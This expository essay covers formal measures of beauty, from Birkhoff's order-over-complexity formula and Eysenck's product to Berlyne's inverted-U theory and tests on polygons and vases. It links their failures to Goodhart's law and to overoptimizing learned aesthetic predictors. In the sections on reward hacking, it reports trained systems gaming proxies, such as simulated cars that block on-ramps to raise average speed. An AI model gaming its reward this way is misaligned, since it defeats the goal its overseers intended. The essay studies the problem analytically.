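# Formal measures of beauty and what their failure teaches about optimizing learned aesthetic predictors

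## What it means to measure beauty, and to optimize the measure

An aesthetic measure is a formula, written by a person, that computes a beauty score from properties of an object, such as a polygon's symmetry or number of sides. An aesthetic predictor is a neural network that learns from human ratings to give images a similar score. Both belong to computational aesthetics, a field that writers often trace to *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) by the American mathematician George David Birkhoff. His formula divides an object's order by its complexity, as Brachmann and Redies recount in *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* (2017).

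The experimental study of beauty began earlier, in 1876, when the German psychologist Gustav Fechner published a book that tried to show, among other things, that people prefer rectangles in the proportions of the golden ratio, about 1.618 to 1. Fechner also took up the old idea of unity in variety, which holds that a pleasing object balances order against variety. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2018) traces this idea back through Hutcheson and Descartes to Plotinus.

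A beauty score can predict how people will rate existing objects, as when a photo-sharing site ranks its uploads. It can also guide the choice or creation of new objects that score high, as when a camera keeps the best of ten shots or, with stronger optimization, a company retrains an image generator until its pictures score higher. The two uses are closely related. Galanter, whom Brachmann and Redies cite, argued that making art always requires evaluating it, because artists judge their own work in small steps as they make it. But a score that is good enough for predicting ratings may not be good enough for choosing or making new objects.

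### Testing a prediction

Researchers test a score against beauty ratings, the numbers people give when asked how beautiful or likable an object is. They usually average the ratings across people, so a pattern that five people rate 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 on a ten-point scale has a mean rating of 5. Averaging reduces the effect of any one viewer's mood, but it also hides lasting differences in taste, so a formula can match the mean ratings well and still match most individuals poorly.

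A formula for beauty is usually judged by the correlation *r* between its scores and people's ratings. When the scores and ratings are plotted against each other, *r* is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. Suppose a formula gives four patterns the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their mean ratings are 2, 4, 3 and 5. The scores differ from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the ratings differ from theirs by −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 4, and the squared differences add up to 5 in each set, so *r* = 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8.

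Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the squared spread in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for. Here it is 0.64, so the best line through the four points leaves 36 percent of the squared spread unexplained. The variance explained drops quickly as the correlation weakens, from 49 percent at a correlation of 0.7 to only 4 percent at 0.2.

Published measures of beauty vary widely in how well they match people's preferences. Van Geert and Wagemans describe an experiment by Wilson and Chatterjee in which a computed measure of visual balance explained between 44 and 78 percent of the variance in preference for simple images of circles, hexagons and squares, a correlation of about 0.66 to 0.88. The rule of thirds, which places the focus of a picture a third of the way in from its edge, did much worse. Amirshahi and colleagues found that aesthetic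 ratings of a large set of photographs correlated only weakly with people's judgments of how well each photograph followed the rule, and not at all with computed versions of it. A correlation depends on both the score and the set of objects, so it may not hold for another set.

Studies of photographs often replace the correlation with a cruder test. They sort the images into a high-rated and a low-rated class and count how often the program picks the right class. Datta and colleagues did this with 3,581 pictures from the website Photo.net and 56 features, among them colorfulness and the rule of thirds. Brachmann and Redies criticize such data because the raters are mostly anonymous and nobody knows what screens they used or in what order they saw the pictures.

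### Choosing the best of a hundred

A measure predicts liking well when its scores agree with liking across a whole collection, but the result of optimizing it depends on the few objects that score highest. A short calculation connects prediction and optimization.

We assume that score and liking are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line with normal scatter around it links them. When both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an object with score *s* has an expected liking of *r* × *s*, where *r* is the correlation between score and liking. If we draw 100 objects at random and keep the one with the highest score, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The expected liking of that object is therefore 2.51 × *r*. The same reasoning works for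 other numbers of candidates, with a different value in place of 2.51.

| Correlation *r* | Variance explained | Liking, best of 10 | Liking, best of 100 | Liking, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.70 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |

An object half a standard deviation above the mean ranks above about 69 of 100 random ones, which is more than one might expect from a formula that explains 4 percent of the variance. An object 1.76 standard deviations above the mean ranks above about 96. More candidates always help, but with diminishing returns, because the expected maximum of *n* draws grows no faster than the square root of 2 ln *n*.

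The object with the highest score will often not be the one people like best. With 100 objects, the correlation between score and liking has to reach about 0.91 for an even chance that the same object ranks first on both. The mismatch may matter little, because the object people like second best may be nearly as good.

This calculation is the favorable case because it assumes that the same straight line relates score to liking everywhere, up to the highest score anyone will reach. An ordinary test of prediction gives little evidence for that assumption because extreme objects are rare. Suppose that *r* is 0.7 in general, but that people like the objects in the collection's top one percent by score no more, on average, than a typical object. The correlation over the whole collection drops only to about 0.66, a change that a study of a few hundred objects could easily miss. But the expected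 liking of the highest-scoring of 100 objects drops from 1.76 to about 0.54, because that object comes from the collection's top one percent 63 times out of 100. With 10,000 objects, it practically always does, and the gain disappears.

### Goodhart's law

A beauty score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several mechanisms that the slogan covers.

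One of them is ordinary regression to the mean. Write the proxy as the goal plus random noise. An object with a very high proxy value probably has a high goal value and also some lucky noise, so the goal falls short of the proxy. No imperfect measure escapes this, and it is the only thing that goes wrong in the table above. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact rule for independent normal noise: of every unit gained in the proxy, the goal gains on average the fraction

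Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)),

which is simply *r* squared. The fraction is never negative. Under regression alone, then, a higher score never means a lower expected liking, and if liking falls while the score rises, something else must be at work.

One candidate is the shape of the error's distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting for ever higher proxy values eventually gains nothing when the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that huge errors are far more common than huge values of the goal. A very high proxy value is then almost always due to a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, and proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers.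 How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that the language-model scores they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for a measure's breakdown at extreme values, which does not depend on noise. People learn a relation from ordinary cases, and the search then moves to cases unlike them. Sometimes the relation was a simplification that left out terms too small to notice in ordinary cases. Sometimes the conditions change, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge can withstand and the readings come out too low. Suppose a formula for beauty is fitted to patterns of five to thirty lines, in which more lines please more. It would give a pattern of thirty thousand lines a very high score, even though the pattern would look like a gray smear. Learned scores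 have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

The last relevant kind is active exploitation. According to a story that may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An image generator has no such motive, but training it on a score has a similar effect, because the training process keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that the makers of the score never considered.

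Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal variety, which applies when people edit objects to raise a measure. If skilled photographers tend to own high-resolution cameras, resolution will correlate with how much people like a photo, but enlarging the file of a dull snapshot won't make people like it more.

### Generators, rewards and three strengths of search

A generator is a program or model that produces images. The reward is the score that its developers train it to raise. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse.

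*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more strictly. A proxy must correlate with the true goal over the behavior of some ordinary baseline system, and hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than that baseline. The clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Among normal drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left other drivers stuck on the ramps. In all five settings the researchers tried, including text generation, the proxy correlated with the goal at the start, but unrestrained optimization of the proxy led to worse performance on the goal than the baseline.

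How much damage a flawed score does depends on how hard something searches for high values. Three methods recur in work on images:

- Picking the best of *n* means producing *n* images, scoring them and keeping the highest, with no change to the generator.
- Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, adjusting it after each batch so that images with high rewards become more likely.
- Following the score's gradient means computing which small change to the pixels, or to the generator's parameters, raises the score fastest, making that change, and repeating.

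*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment similar to the best-of-100 calculation. For each of 200 prompts, the image generator FLUX.1-dev produced about 96 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that a widely used aesthetic predictor scored highest. The mean aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38. A measure of how well the picture matches its prompt fell from 0.71 to 0.69, while a language model's overall grade for the images rose from 84.3 to 86.0 out of 100. Because the judge was a machine, this is only indirect evidence about what people like, but it looks like regression to the mean with little additional harm. On a second benchmark, which tests only whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, the same selection lowered the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58. Ma and colleagues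 think the damage was mild because selection doesn't change the generator, so every winner is an image it could have produced anyway.

Gao and colleagues compared selection with reinforcement learning directly, on text. Human judgments are expensive, so they let one large model supply the "true" score, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. Under both methods the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* it followed the curve

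*R* = *d* (α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the imitation, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They fitted the curve on values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much farther for the same improvement, although its true score reached a higher peak before declining.

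Developers often restrain such training with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the output distribution moves away from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can still raise its average reward enormously with very little divergence, by very rarely producing an output with a huge mistaken reward. Best-of-*n* is safer because selecting from *n* candidates can shift the distribution by only about log *n*. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses this to derive a limit on the reward that selection can reach for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

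Best-of-*n* finds a high-scoring image only if one turns up by chance, whereas gradient ascent changes the image at each step in a direction that raises its score. When the steps change pixels directly, nothing in the method keeps the result close to any image that a person has rated.

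## Order divided by complexity, or multiplied by it

George David Birkhoff (1884–1944) was best known for his work on dynamical systems, and he came to aesthetics by way of music. As a student at Harvard he had puzzled over what makes a tune melodious, according to Science News' *A Measure of Beauty*, and in the early 1930s he spent a year traveling the world to study art, music and poetry. The result was the formula

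*M* = *O*/*C*,

in which *M* is the aesthetic measure of an object, *O* its order and *C* its complexity. Birkhoff applied it to polygons, ornaments, vases, chords, melodies and poems.

### Effort and reward

Birkhoff divided order by complexity because he thought of beauty as a reward for effort. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) describes three stages in his account of the experience. A person first pays attention to an object, which takes more effort if the object is more complex. A feeling of value then rewards this effort. Finally, the person realizes that the object has a harmony or symmetry, which may be partly hidden and which Birkhoff considered necessary for the feeling.

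To measure complexity, Birkhoff counted the parts of an object that each need a separate act of attention, such as the notes of a melody or the edges of a tile. To measure order, he added up the object's pleasing features, such as repetition, symmetry and balance, and subtracted displeasing ones, such as dissonance or a lack of clarity. He included only what he called formal associations, which come from simple properties of the object. He left out connotative associations, meaning everything else the object brings to mind, such as the usefulness of a polygon.

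The ratio measures order per unit of complexity. An ornament with twice the order and twice the complexity of another therefore gets the same score, even if it looks much richer. Douchová reports the objection that such a formula measures aesthetic efficiency more than aesthetic quality.

Birkhoff's measure is always the ratio of order to complexity, but each kind of object needs its own definitions of the two. *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure* (Garabedian, 1934) quotes his aim of defining them "within each class of aesthetic objects." Comparing a vase's score with a polygon's therefore makes little sense.

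### Scoring a polygon

Birkhoff scored 90 polygons. He treated them as similar in size, ignored color and material, and used the formula

*M* = (*V* + *E* + *R* + *HV* − *F*)/*C*.

Douchová explains the terms as follows:

- *C*, the complexity, is the number of distinct straight lines on which the edges lie.
- *V*, vertical symmetry, is 1 if the left half mirrors the right half and 0 otherwise.
- *E*, equilibrium, is 1 if the shape looks securely balanced, 0 if it looks only just balanced and −1 if it looks unbalanced. A shape with vertical symmetry always gets 1.
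- *R*, rotational symmetry, depends on how many times the shape coincides with itself in a full turn. For a shape that also has vertical symmetry, *R* is half that number, up to a maximum of 3. Most other shapes get 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd.
- *HV* is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, as in a rectangle or a block letter H. It is 1 if the edges fit a tilted or partly diagonal grid, and 0 otherwise.
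- *F*, unsatisfactory form, is a penalty of 1 for one fault and 2 for two or more. Angles under 20 degrees are a fault, and so are corners that lie closer together than a tenth of the shape's greatest span.

| Shape | *V* | *E* | *R* | *HV* | *F* | Order | Lines | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Rectangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
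| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Five-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.90 |

The equilateral triangle coincides with itself three times in a full turn, so *R* is 3/2. Its total order of 3.5, divided by its three lines, gives a score of 7/6. The six-pointed star has twelve edges, but they lie on only six lines, so its complexity is 6. Its order is also 6, the same as the square's, but it scores lower because that order is divided by six instead of four.

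The upright square scores 1.5, more than any other polygon. The most order that any polygon can have is 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7, so a shape whose edges lie on five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. Triangles score at most 7/6. A shape on four lines can coincide with itself at most four times in a full turn, so *R* is at most 2, the order is at most 6 and *M* is at most 1.5. To get all six points, it needs fourfold symmetry and only horizontal and vertical edges, and the upright square is the only four-line shape with both. A square standing on a corner loses a point of *HV* and scores 1.25.

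Birkhoff stated this result himself. He put the word "theorem" in quotation marks and added that such mathematical treatment "becomes a mere game if carried too far."

The scoring rules have other odd consequences. Every rectangle gets 1.25 unless it is thin enough, or close enough to a square, to incur a penalty, so the formula gives no advantage to Fechner's golden ratio. A third fault does not lower the score, because *F* stops at 2. When order is negative, making an ugly shape more complicated can raise its score. A shape with an order of −3 scores −1 if its edges lie on three lines but −0.25 if they lie on twelve. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of complexity as an effort that needs a reward.

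### Designing by the formula

Birkhoff meant the formula to help people make things as well as judge them. Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011) lists maxims he drew from it, including one to unify a work as far as possible without losing variety. In 1934 the journalist Marjorie Van de Water wrote that architects could now test their designs against an objective formula as well as their own feeling.

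Birkhoff did not simply recommend whatever scored highest. When the soundtrack took up part of the film's width and left the picture almost square, he advised against a square screen. He argued that a picture frame should be neutral, and that obvious ratios such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 bring in irrelevant associations. Those same ratios earn points in his formula for vases. Whether a feature improves or spoils an object can depend on the object's purpose, which the formula leaves out.

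He also wrote a poem using his formula for verse, which adds points for rhyme, alliteration, assonance and musical sounds and subtracts them for too much alliteration or too many consonants. According to Science News, his six lines scored 0.62. A stanza of Tennyson's "Come into the garden, Maud" scores 0.77, and Futility Closet gives 0.83 for the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan." Both poets scored higher without knowing the formula, but one mathematician writing one short poem is a very weak search for high scores.

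Birkhoff saw another difficulty with designing by rule. In his chapter on vases, which Garabedian quotes, he wrote that being explicitly aware of an object's simple ratios probably makes it slightly less enjoyable, because people most enjoy relationships they feel intuitively. If he was right, a designer who makes the ratios too obvious may reduce the pleasure they were meant to produce.

### Tests on volunteers

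Yaffe (1972) points out in *Can aesthetic preferences be quantified?* that Birkhoff never tested his formula on other people. Birkhoff instead calculated *M* for examples of each kind of object and reported that it agreed well with his own sense of their beauty. He found that a good melody could not have a low *M*, nor a poor one a high *M*. Garabedian was unimpressed by this agreement because he thought the musical formulas only restated rules that theorists had already drawn from the works of the masters, and so were bound to fit.

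Independent tests by psychologists soon followed, from R. C. Davis (1936), John Gilbert Beebe-Center and Carroll Pratt (1937), D. J. Wilson (1939) and Hans Eysenck (1941). According to Douchová, the researchers usually showed volunteers a set of objects, often polygons, asked which they preferred, and checked whether the answers correlated with *M*. None of these studies supported the formula, and neither did G. W. Granger's test on color harmony in 1955. Douchová's summary gives the conclusions without the correlations, so it does not show whether the formula had slight predictive value or did no better than chance. Science News' *From the January 9, 1937, issue* (1937), however, reported that the formula's values agreed with people's emotional judgments.

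If a formula fails such tests on polygons, erratic ratings seem unlikely to be the reason. In *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971), 179 British students rated 135 polygons and 131 designs on a five-point scale, while 115 Japanese students rated one set or the other. The two groups' average ratings correlated highly for both sets. The study did not test Birkhoff's formula, but its results mean that a good formula would have had a stable average to predict.

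Yaffe gives three reasons for the failure. Birkhoff's theory required the eye to move smoothly around the outline of a figure, building up tension, but eyes do not move that way. Birkhoff also ignored differences between people. Finally, he combined order and complexity in the wrong way, a criticism that came from Eysenck, who proposed his own formula.

### Eysenck's product

Eysenck, a psychologist in London, accepted that beauty depends on order and complexity. What he objected to was Birkhoff's method. Birkhoff had reasoned his way to a list of features and a rule for combining them, and Eysenck thought that both should come from experiments. He therefore used people's preferences among simple polygons to work out which features mattered and how they combined. The result, as Van Geert and Wagemans recount, was

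*M* = *O* × *C*.

Complexity now raises the score. Multiplying Birkhoff's own values for order and complexity roughly shows the effect, although Eysenck chose his own features and would have obtained different numbers. The upright square scores 6 × 4 = 24, the equilateral triangle 10.5 and the six-pointed star 36. This moves the star from last of the three under division to first.

The two formulas also behave differently when maximized. With Birkhoff's terms, the ratio is highest for a square, but the product has no maximum. A regular polygon with a thousand sides gets five points for symmetry and balance and loses at most two for faults, so its order is at least 3 and its product at least 3,000, more than a hundred times that of the square. A polygon with two thousand sides would score at least 6,000, though both would look like circles.

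Both formulas can be seen as versions of the old principle of unity in variety. As *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* explains, the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson applied this principle to polygons long before Birkhoff. He ranked regular polygons with more sides higher, up to the limit of what people can comfortably take in, so for him variety added to beauty. Birkhoff also believed that his formula expressed unity in variety, but in his formula variety lowers the score. Since the principle is compatible with these opposite predictions, it cannot settle which is right.

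In a 1968 experiment, Eisenman and Gellens varied both the symmetry of figures and their number of vertices. Birkhoff's ratio favors simple symmetric figures, while Eysenck's product favors complex symmetric ones. Participants strongly preferred the complex symmetric figures to the other three kinds. Later work on outlines also favors the product. *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) reports that people found polygons more attractive when their outlines were longer. When all the outlines had the same length, people preferred shapes with more concavities.

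These results count against dividing by complexity, but they do not establish multiplication, because adding order and complexity would also put complex symmetric figures first. Under multiplication, but not addition, extra complexity should matter more in a highly ordered figure than in a disordered one. *Correlation Between Human Aesthetic Judgement and Spatial Complexity Measure*, by Javaheri Javid, Blackwell and colleagues, reports evidence of the opposite. They took twelve black-and-white patterns from an earlier experiment with 55 psychology students and measured complexity as the average uncertainty about a pixel's color that remains when the color of its neighbor is known. This measure's correlation with the students' ordering from not beautiful to beautiful was 0.93 among the six asymmetric patterns and −0.03 among the six symmetric ones.

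With only six patterns, a rough 95 percent confidence interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The symmetric patterns also differed in how many axes of symmetry they had, which could have hidden an effect. The comparison therefore neither supports nor refutes the product.

Eysenck expected his formula to apply to any set of visual objects, but he thought the final version would have to be more complicated. Others continued to disagree about whether complexity increases or decreases beauty. In the 1950s and 1960s, the French information theorist Abraham Moles adopted the product of order and complexity, while the German philosopher Max Bense kept the ratio of order to complexity.

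The psychologists Frans Boselie and Emanuel Leeuwenberg reexamined Birkhoff's theory in 1985, and Van Geert and Wagemans cite them for the conclusion that no convincing evidence supports it. In 1996 Leeuwenberg and Peter van der Helm proposed that the strength of a visual regularity equals the evidence for it divided by the total amount of information in the pattern. This is almost Birkhoff's formula, but it describes how people perceive regularity, not how much they like it. Birkhoff may have found a reasonable measure of how noticeable order is and mistaken it for a measure of beauty.

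A simpler explanation for the change of sign is that complexity may also help in some sets of objects and hurt in others. If people like moderate complexity best, as the psychologist Daniel Berlyne later argued, they will prefer the more complex of the simple figures and the less complex of the elaborate ones. The definitions also matter. Van Geert and Wagemans distinguish complexity, the quantity and variety of what a figure contains, from order, which is how well its parts are organized. A figure can then have a great deal of both, and whether adding more parts makes people like it better is a question for experiment, though Birkhoff had assumed an answer when he divided order by complexity.

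### Twenty-five vases

Birkhoff trusted his formula less for vases than for polygons and ornaments. He called his theory of vases "more questionable" and scored only eight, all Chinese, of which a Ming jar ranked first with 0.80. In *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) tested the formula in detail, comparing *M* with people's ratings and then looking for a better predictor of those ratings.

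In Birkhoff's vase formula, complexity is the number of characteristic points on the outline, including its ends, its widest and narrowest places, its corners, and the places where it changes from bulging outward to curving inward. These points define a set of horizontal and vertical distances. Order is the number of independent pairs of these distances in a ratio of 1 to 1 or 1 to 2, counting at most four ratios between widths, four between heights, and two between a width and a height.

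One of Hübner and Ufken's vases has five characteristic points on each side: the top, the narrowest place, the change of curve, the widest place and the base. This makes its complexity 10. The vase is equally wide at the top, the change of curve and the base, which gives two independent 1 to 1 ratios. The four vertical gaps between neighboring points are equal, which gives three more. The order is therefore 5, and *M* is 5/10, or 0.5.

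Hübner and Ufken drew 25 symbolic vases by combining five S-shaped outlines, from gently to strongly curved, with five widths at the base and top. Sixty people, most of them university students, saw the vases one at a time in an online experiment and marked how much they liked each on a scale recorded as 1 to 100. The researchers treat these answers as beauty ratings, although the question was about liking. The vases' average ratings ranged from 15 to 71, and the raters agreed fairly well, so there were large, stable differences for the formula to predict.

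*M* took only two values across the 25 vases. Its correlation with the average ratings was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few objects. The main reason is that Birkhoff's ratios are all or nothing, so a vase that misses a 1 to 2 ratio by a few percent gets no more credit than one that misses it by far more. In 1999 the Czech researcher Tomáš Staudek had tried to fix this by giving partial credit to ratios within a set tolerance of the ideal. With a tolerance of 10 percent, his version reached a correlation of 0.48.

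The coarseness of *M* only partly explains the low correlation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a score with only two values can still correlate with them at about 0.80 if it separates the better-liked half from the rest. Birkhoff's ratios correlated at 0.20, so they did not separate the vases that way. The best-liked vase had one of the higher *M* scores, but so did others that people liked less, and someone choosing by *M* could not have told them apart.

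Hübner and Ufken then fitted a regression, an equation whose coefficients are chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. It used the curvature of the outline, the width of the base, their squares and the interactions between them, and it explained 96 percent of the variance in the average ratings. A second regression showed that the interactions mostly reflected the ratio between the narrowest and the widest part of the vase. People liked vases best when this ratio was moderate. The best value ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, depending on how wide the vase was, whereas Birkhoff had set the ideal at 0.5 for all vases. Curvature also mattered in its own right, since adding it to an equation that already contained the width and this ratio raised the explained variance from 90 to 96 percent.

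The regression's 96 percent and *M*'s 4 percent are not directly comparable, because Birkhoff settled on his formula ninety years before these vases were drawn, while the regression's nine coefficients were fitted to the same 25 averages it explained. Chance alone does not account for the regression's success, since eight irrelevant variables would explain about a third of the variance in 25 averages. The usual correction for the number of variables lowers the figure only from 96 to 94 percent. But the regression has not been tested on new vases. Such a test would keep the coefficients fixed and predict how other people rate vases not used in the fitting. Hübner and Ufken suggest studying vases with other kinds of curves and a more varied group of raters.

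The ratings were also easy to fit, because the vases differed in only two respects, each in five even steps, and the ratings changed smoothly from one vase to the next. Real vases differ in handles, feet, glaze, color and decoration, and nobody has shown that an equation of this kind would fit ratings of them nearly as well.

Even so, the experiment shows that beauty can be predictable within a narrow class of objects although a general formula fails, a distinction the early failures had obscured. People's liking for these vases clearly depended in a regular way on measurable features. *Geometric Regularity, Symmetry and the Perceived Beauty of Simple Shapes* (Friedenberg, 2018) found something similar for triangles, whose beauty ratings rose as their sides became more equal in length and were highest for symmetric shapes. This does not mean that one formula, with features and weights chosen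 in advance, can predict liking in every class of objects. Birkhoff's formula did not predict it even among vases, for which he had written a special version.

Hübner and Ufken kept Birkhoff's emphasis on proportions, which turned out to matter a great deal, but dropped his assumption that the best proportions are simple whole-number ratios, the same for every vase. They estimated the best values from the ratings instead, as Eysenck had wanted to do for polygons. A learned aesthetic predictor uses the same basic method, but fits far more coefficients to far more ratings.

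### The defense that the tests measured the wrong thing

Birkhoff's supporters have one defense that none of these experiments directly tests. In 1968 Harold McWhinnie reviewed the psychological research on the formula and observed that it had studied what people like (aesthetic preference) rather than how they assess the object (aesthetic judgment). Douchová uses this observation to defend the formula. Birkhoff wanted to measure only an object's formal qualities and deliberately excluded personal associations, but volunteers who say what they prefer do not exclude them. Someone may recognize that a square is perfectly regular and still choose a star because it recalls Christmas. Douchová therefore thinks the negative results need careful reevaluation.

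The vase experiment gives the defense some support. Birkhoff had required, on practical grounds, that the narrowest part of a vase be at least an eighth of its height. The four vases out of 25 that broke this rule got the lowest ratings. The lowest-rated by far was 300 pixels tall, with a neck less than five pixels wide. Hübner and Ufken suggest that it looked fragile, hard to grasp and unable to hold more than one flower. Birkhoff's measure deliberately leaves out such judgments about use.

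The defense is weaker for polygons. Birkhoff began with them partly because plain shapes of similar size, without color or material, have few associations. A formula for the formal side of beauty should therefore work best on polygons, but the early studies that used them did not confirm it.

Douchová suggests that a person's final aesthetic judgment may depend on *M* together with other factors. But if *M* were an important ingredient and the other factors varied independently of it, they would only add scatter, and a higher *M* would still go with greater liking across many objects. The correlation would disappear entirely only if the more ordered shapes had less pleasant associations. That may happen in a particular set of objects, but it is strange to assume it happens in experiment after experiment.

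Defenders of the formula who reject ordinary preferences as evidence need another way to test it. They could turn to trained judges, who may be better at setting personal associations aside, but the available evidence on them is unfavorable to Birkhoff. Douchová notes that artists tend to prefer less predictable patterns and take less interest in objects with many regular features. Van Geert and Wagemans describe a study by Weichselbaum and colleagues in which people with more expertise in art gave asymmetric patterns higher beauty ratings. Asking people how orderly a shape looks would test whether *M* measures perceived order, but not whether order makes things beautiful. The only remaining standard is Birkhoff's own opinion, to which he had fitted the formula.

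The defense would also remove most of the formula's practical value. Van de Water had recommended it to designers, potters and others whose products sell because of their looks. Their customers buy what they like, and associations are part of why they like it. If *M* measures only a formal quality that may have nothing to do with liking, a potter who reshapes a vase to raise its *M* has no reason to expect that anyone will like it better.

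## Berlyne's curve of moderate complexity

Birkhoff thought complexity reduced beauty, while Eysenck thought it added to it. Berlyne, who came to aesthetics from the study of curiosity, argued that it could do either, depending on the amount. In books published in 1960 and 1971, he developed the theory that people like moderate complexity best. A graph of liking against complexity should then rise to a peak and fall again, a shape psychologists call an inverted U.

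### From complexity to arousal to liking

Berlyne explained the curve in terms of arousal, which is roughly how calm or excited a person feels. He thought moderate arousal feels good, too little is dull and too much is unpleasant. He also thought novelty, surprise, complexity and conflict all raise arousal. He called these properties collative because noticing them means comparing one thing with another, such as the note a listener hears with the one they expected.

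*Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation* (Nadal, Munar and colleagues, 2010) describes the mechanism as an interaction between brain systems for reward and aversion. If aversion starts at a higher level of arousal than reward but then grows faster, net pleasure rises and then falls as arousal increases. Suppose the reward system adds 1, 4 and 5 points of pleasure at low, medium and high arousal, and the aversion system subtracts 0, 0 and 4. Net pleasure is then 1, 4 and 1. Wilhelm Wundt had proposed a similar curve in 1874 for the intensity of simple stimuli, such as the brightness of a light.

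Studies support the link from complexity to arousal better than the link from arousal to liking. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) found that ratings of complexity and felt arousal correlated at nearly 0.5 for paintings and above 0.85 for music. But people rated the more arousing paintings as less pleasant (a correlation of −0.56), and arousal had almost no relation to beauty (−0.07). Marin and colleagues add that brain research has not supported Berlyne's concept of arousal. According to *Less is more* (2025), nobody yet understands what produces the curve where it appears. The paper suggests that the curve comes from a balance between the benefit of stimulation and the energy the visual system uses to process it.

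Berlyne's curve has an advantage as an optimization target over Eysenck's product, which keeps growing as a polygon gains sides. Berlyne's curve peaks in the middle, so a search for its maximum would stop at a moderately complex object. But the designer has to know where the peak is, and critics have long complained that the theory does not specify this, as *A Complex Story* (Street, Forsythe and colleagues, 2016) points out.

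### A peak that can move

Berlyne had reason not to specify where the peak falls. *Beauty in Snowflakes* (Adkins, 2016) describes experiments from 1970 in which Berlyne showed people line drawings and paintings repeatedly and asked how pleasant they were. People rated complex pictures higher after several showings and simple ones higher after few. Berlyne proposed that repetition lowers arousal, which brings a complex picture down to a pleasant level and makes a simple one boring. The peak therefore moves toward greater complexity as people get used to what they see.

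This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. Suppose a study uses patterns at complexity levels 1 to 10. Liking will rise across the whole set if the peak lies at level 12, and fall if it lies at level 0. In either case, a defender can say the study covered only one side of the curve. Even a peak inside the range can be hard to detect. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, a curve and a straight line fitted people's liking for a set of melodies about equally well, possibly because the melodies differed too little in complexity.

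If a person, under unchanged conditions, liked both simple and complex objects more than those in between, that would contradict the theory wherever the peak lies. The graph of liking against complexity would be an upright U, and no part of an inverted U has that shape.

Researchers can also test whether the peak moves as Berlyne predicted. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, the prediction was that repetition would make people like complex pieces more and simple ones less. Instead, people came to like the music more regardless of its complexity.

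### The evidence from music

The theory's best support comes from music. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research on how preference depends on complexity, familiarity and similar variables. They judged 50 compatible with the curve, five mixed and two incompatible. But they used a "segmented" curve, so a study could count as compatible even if its results matched only one part of the inverted U. The 50 may therefore include studies that found no peak.

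*Emptying rooms*, a later paper by the same researchers, identifies a limit. In a few studies of extreme music, ratings stayed near the minimum however often people heard it. If repetition lowers arousal, it should eventually have made such music more pleasant.

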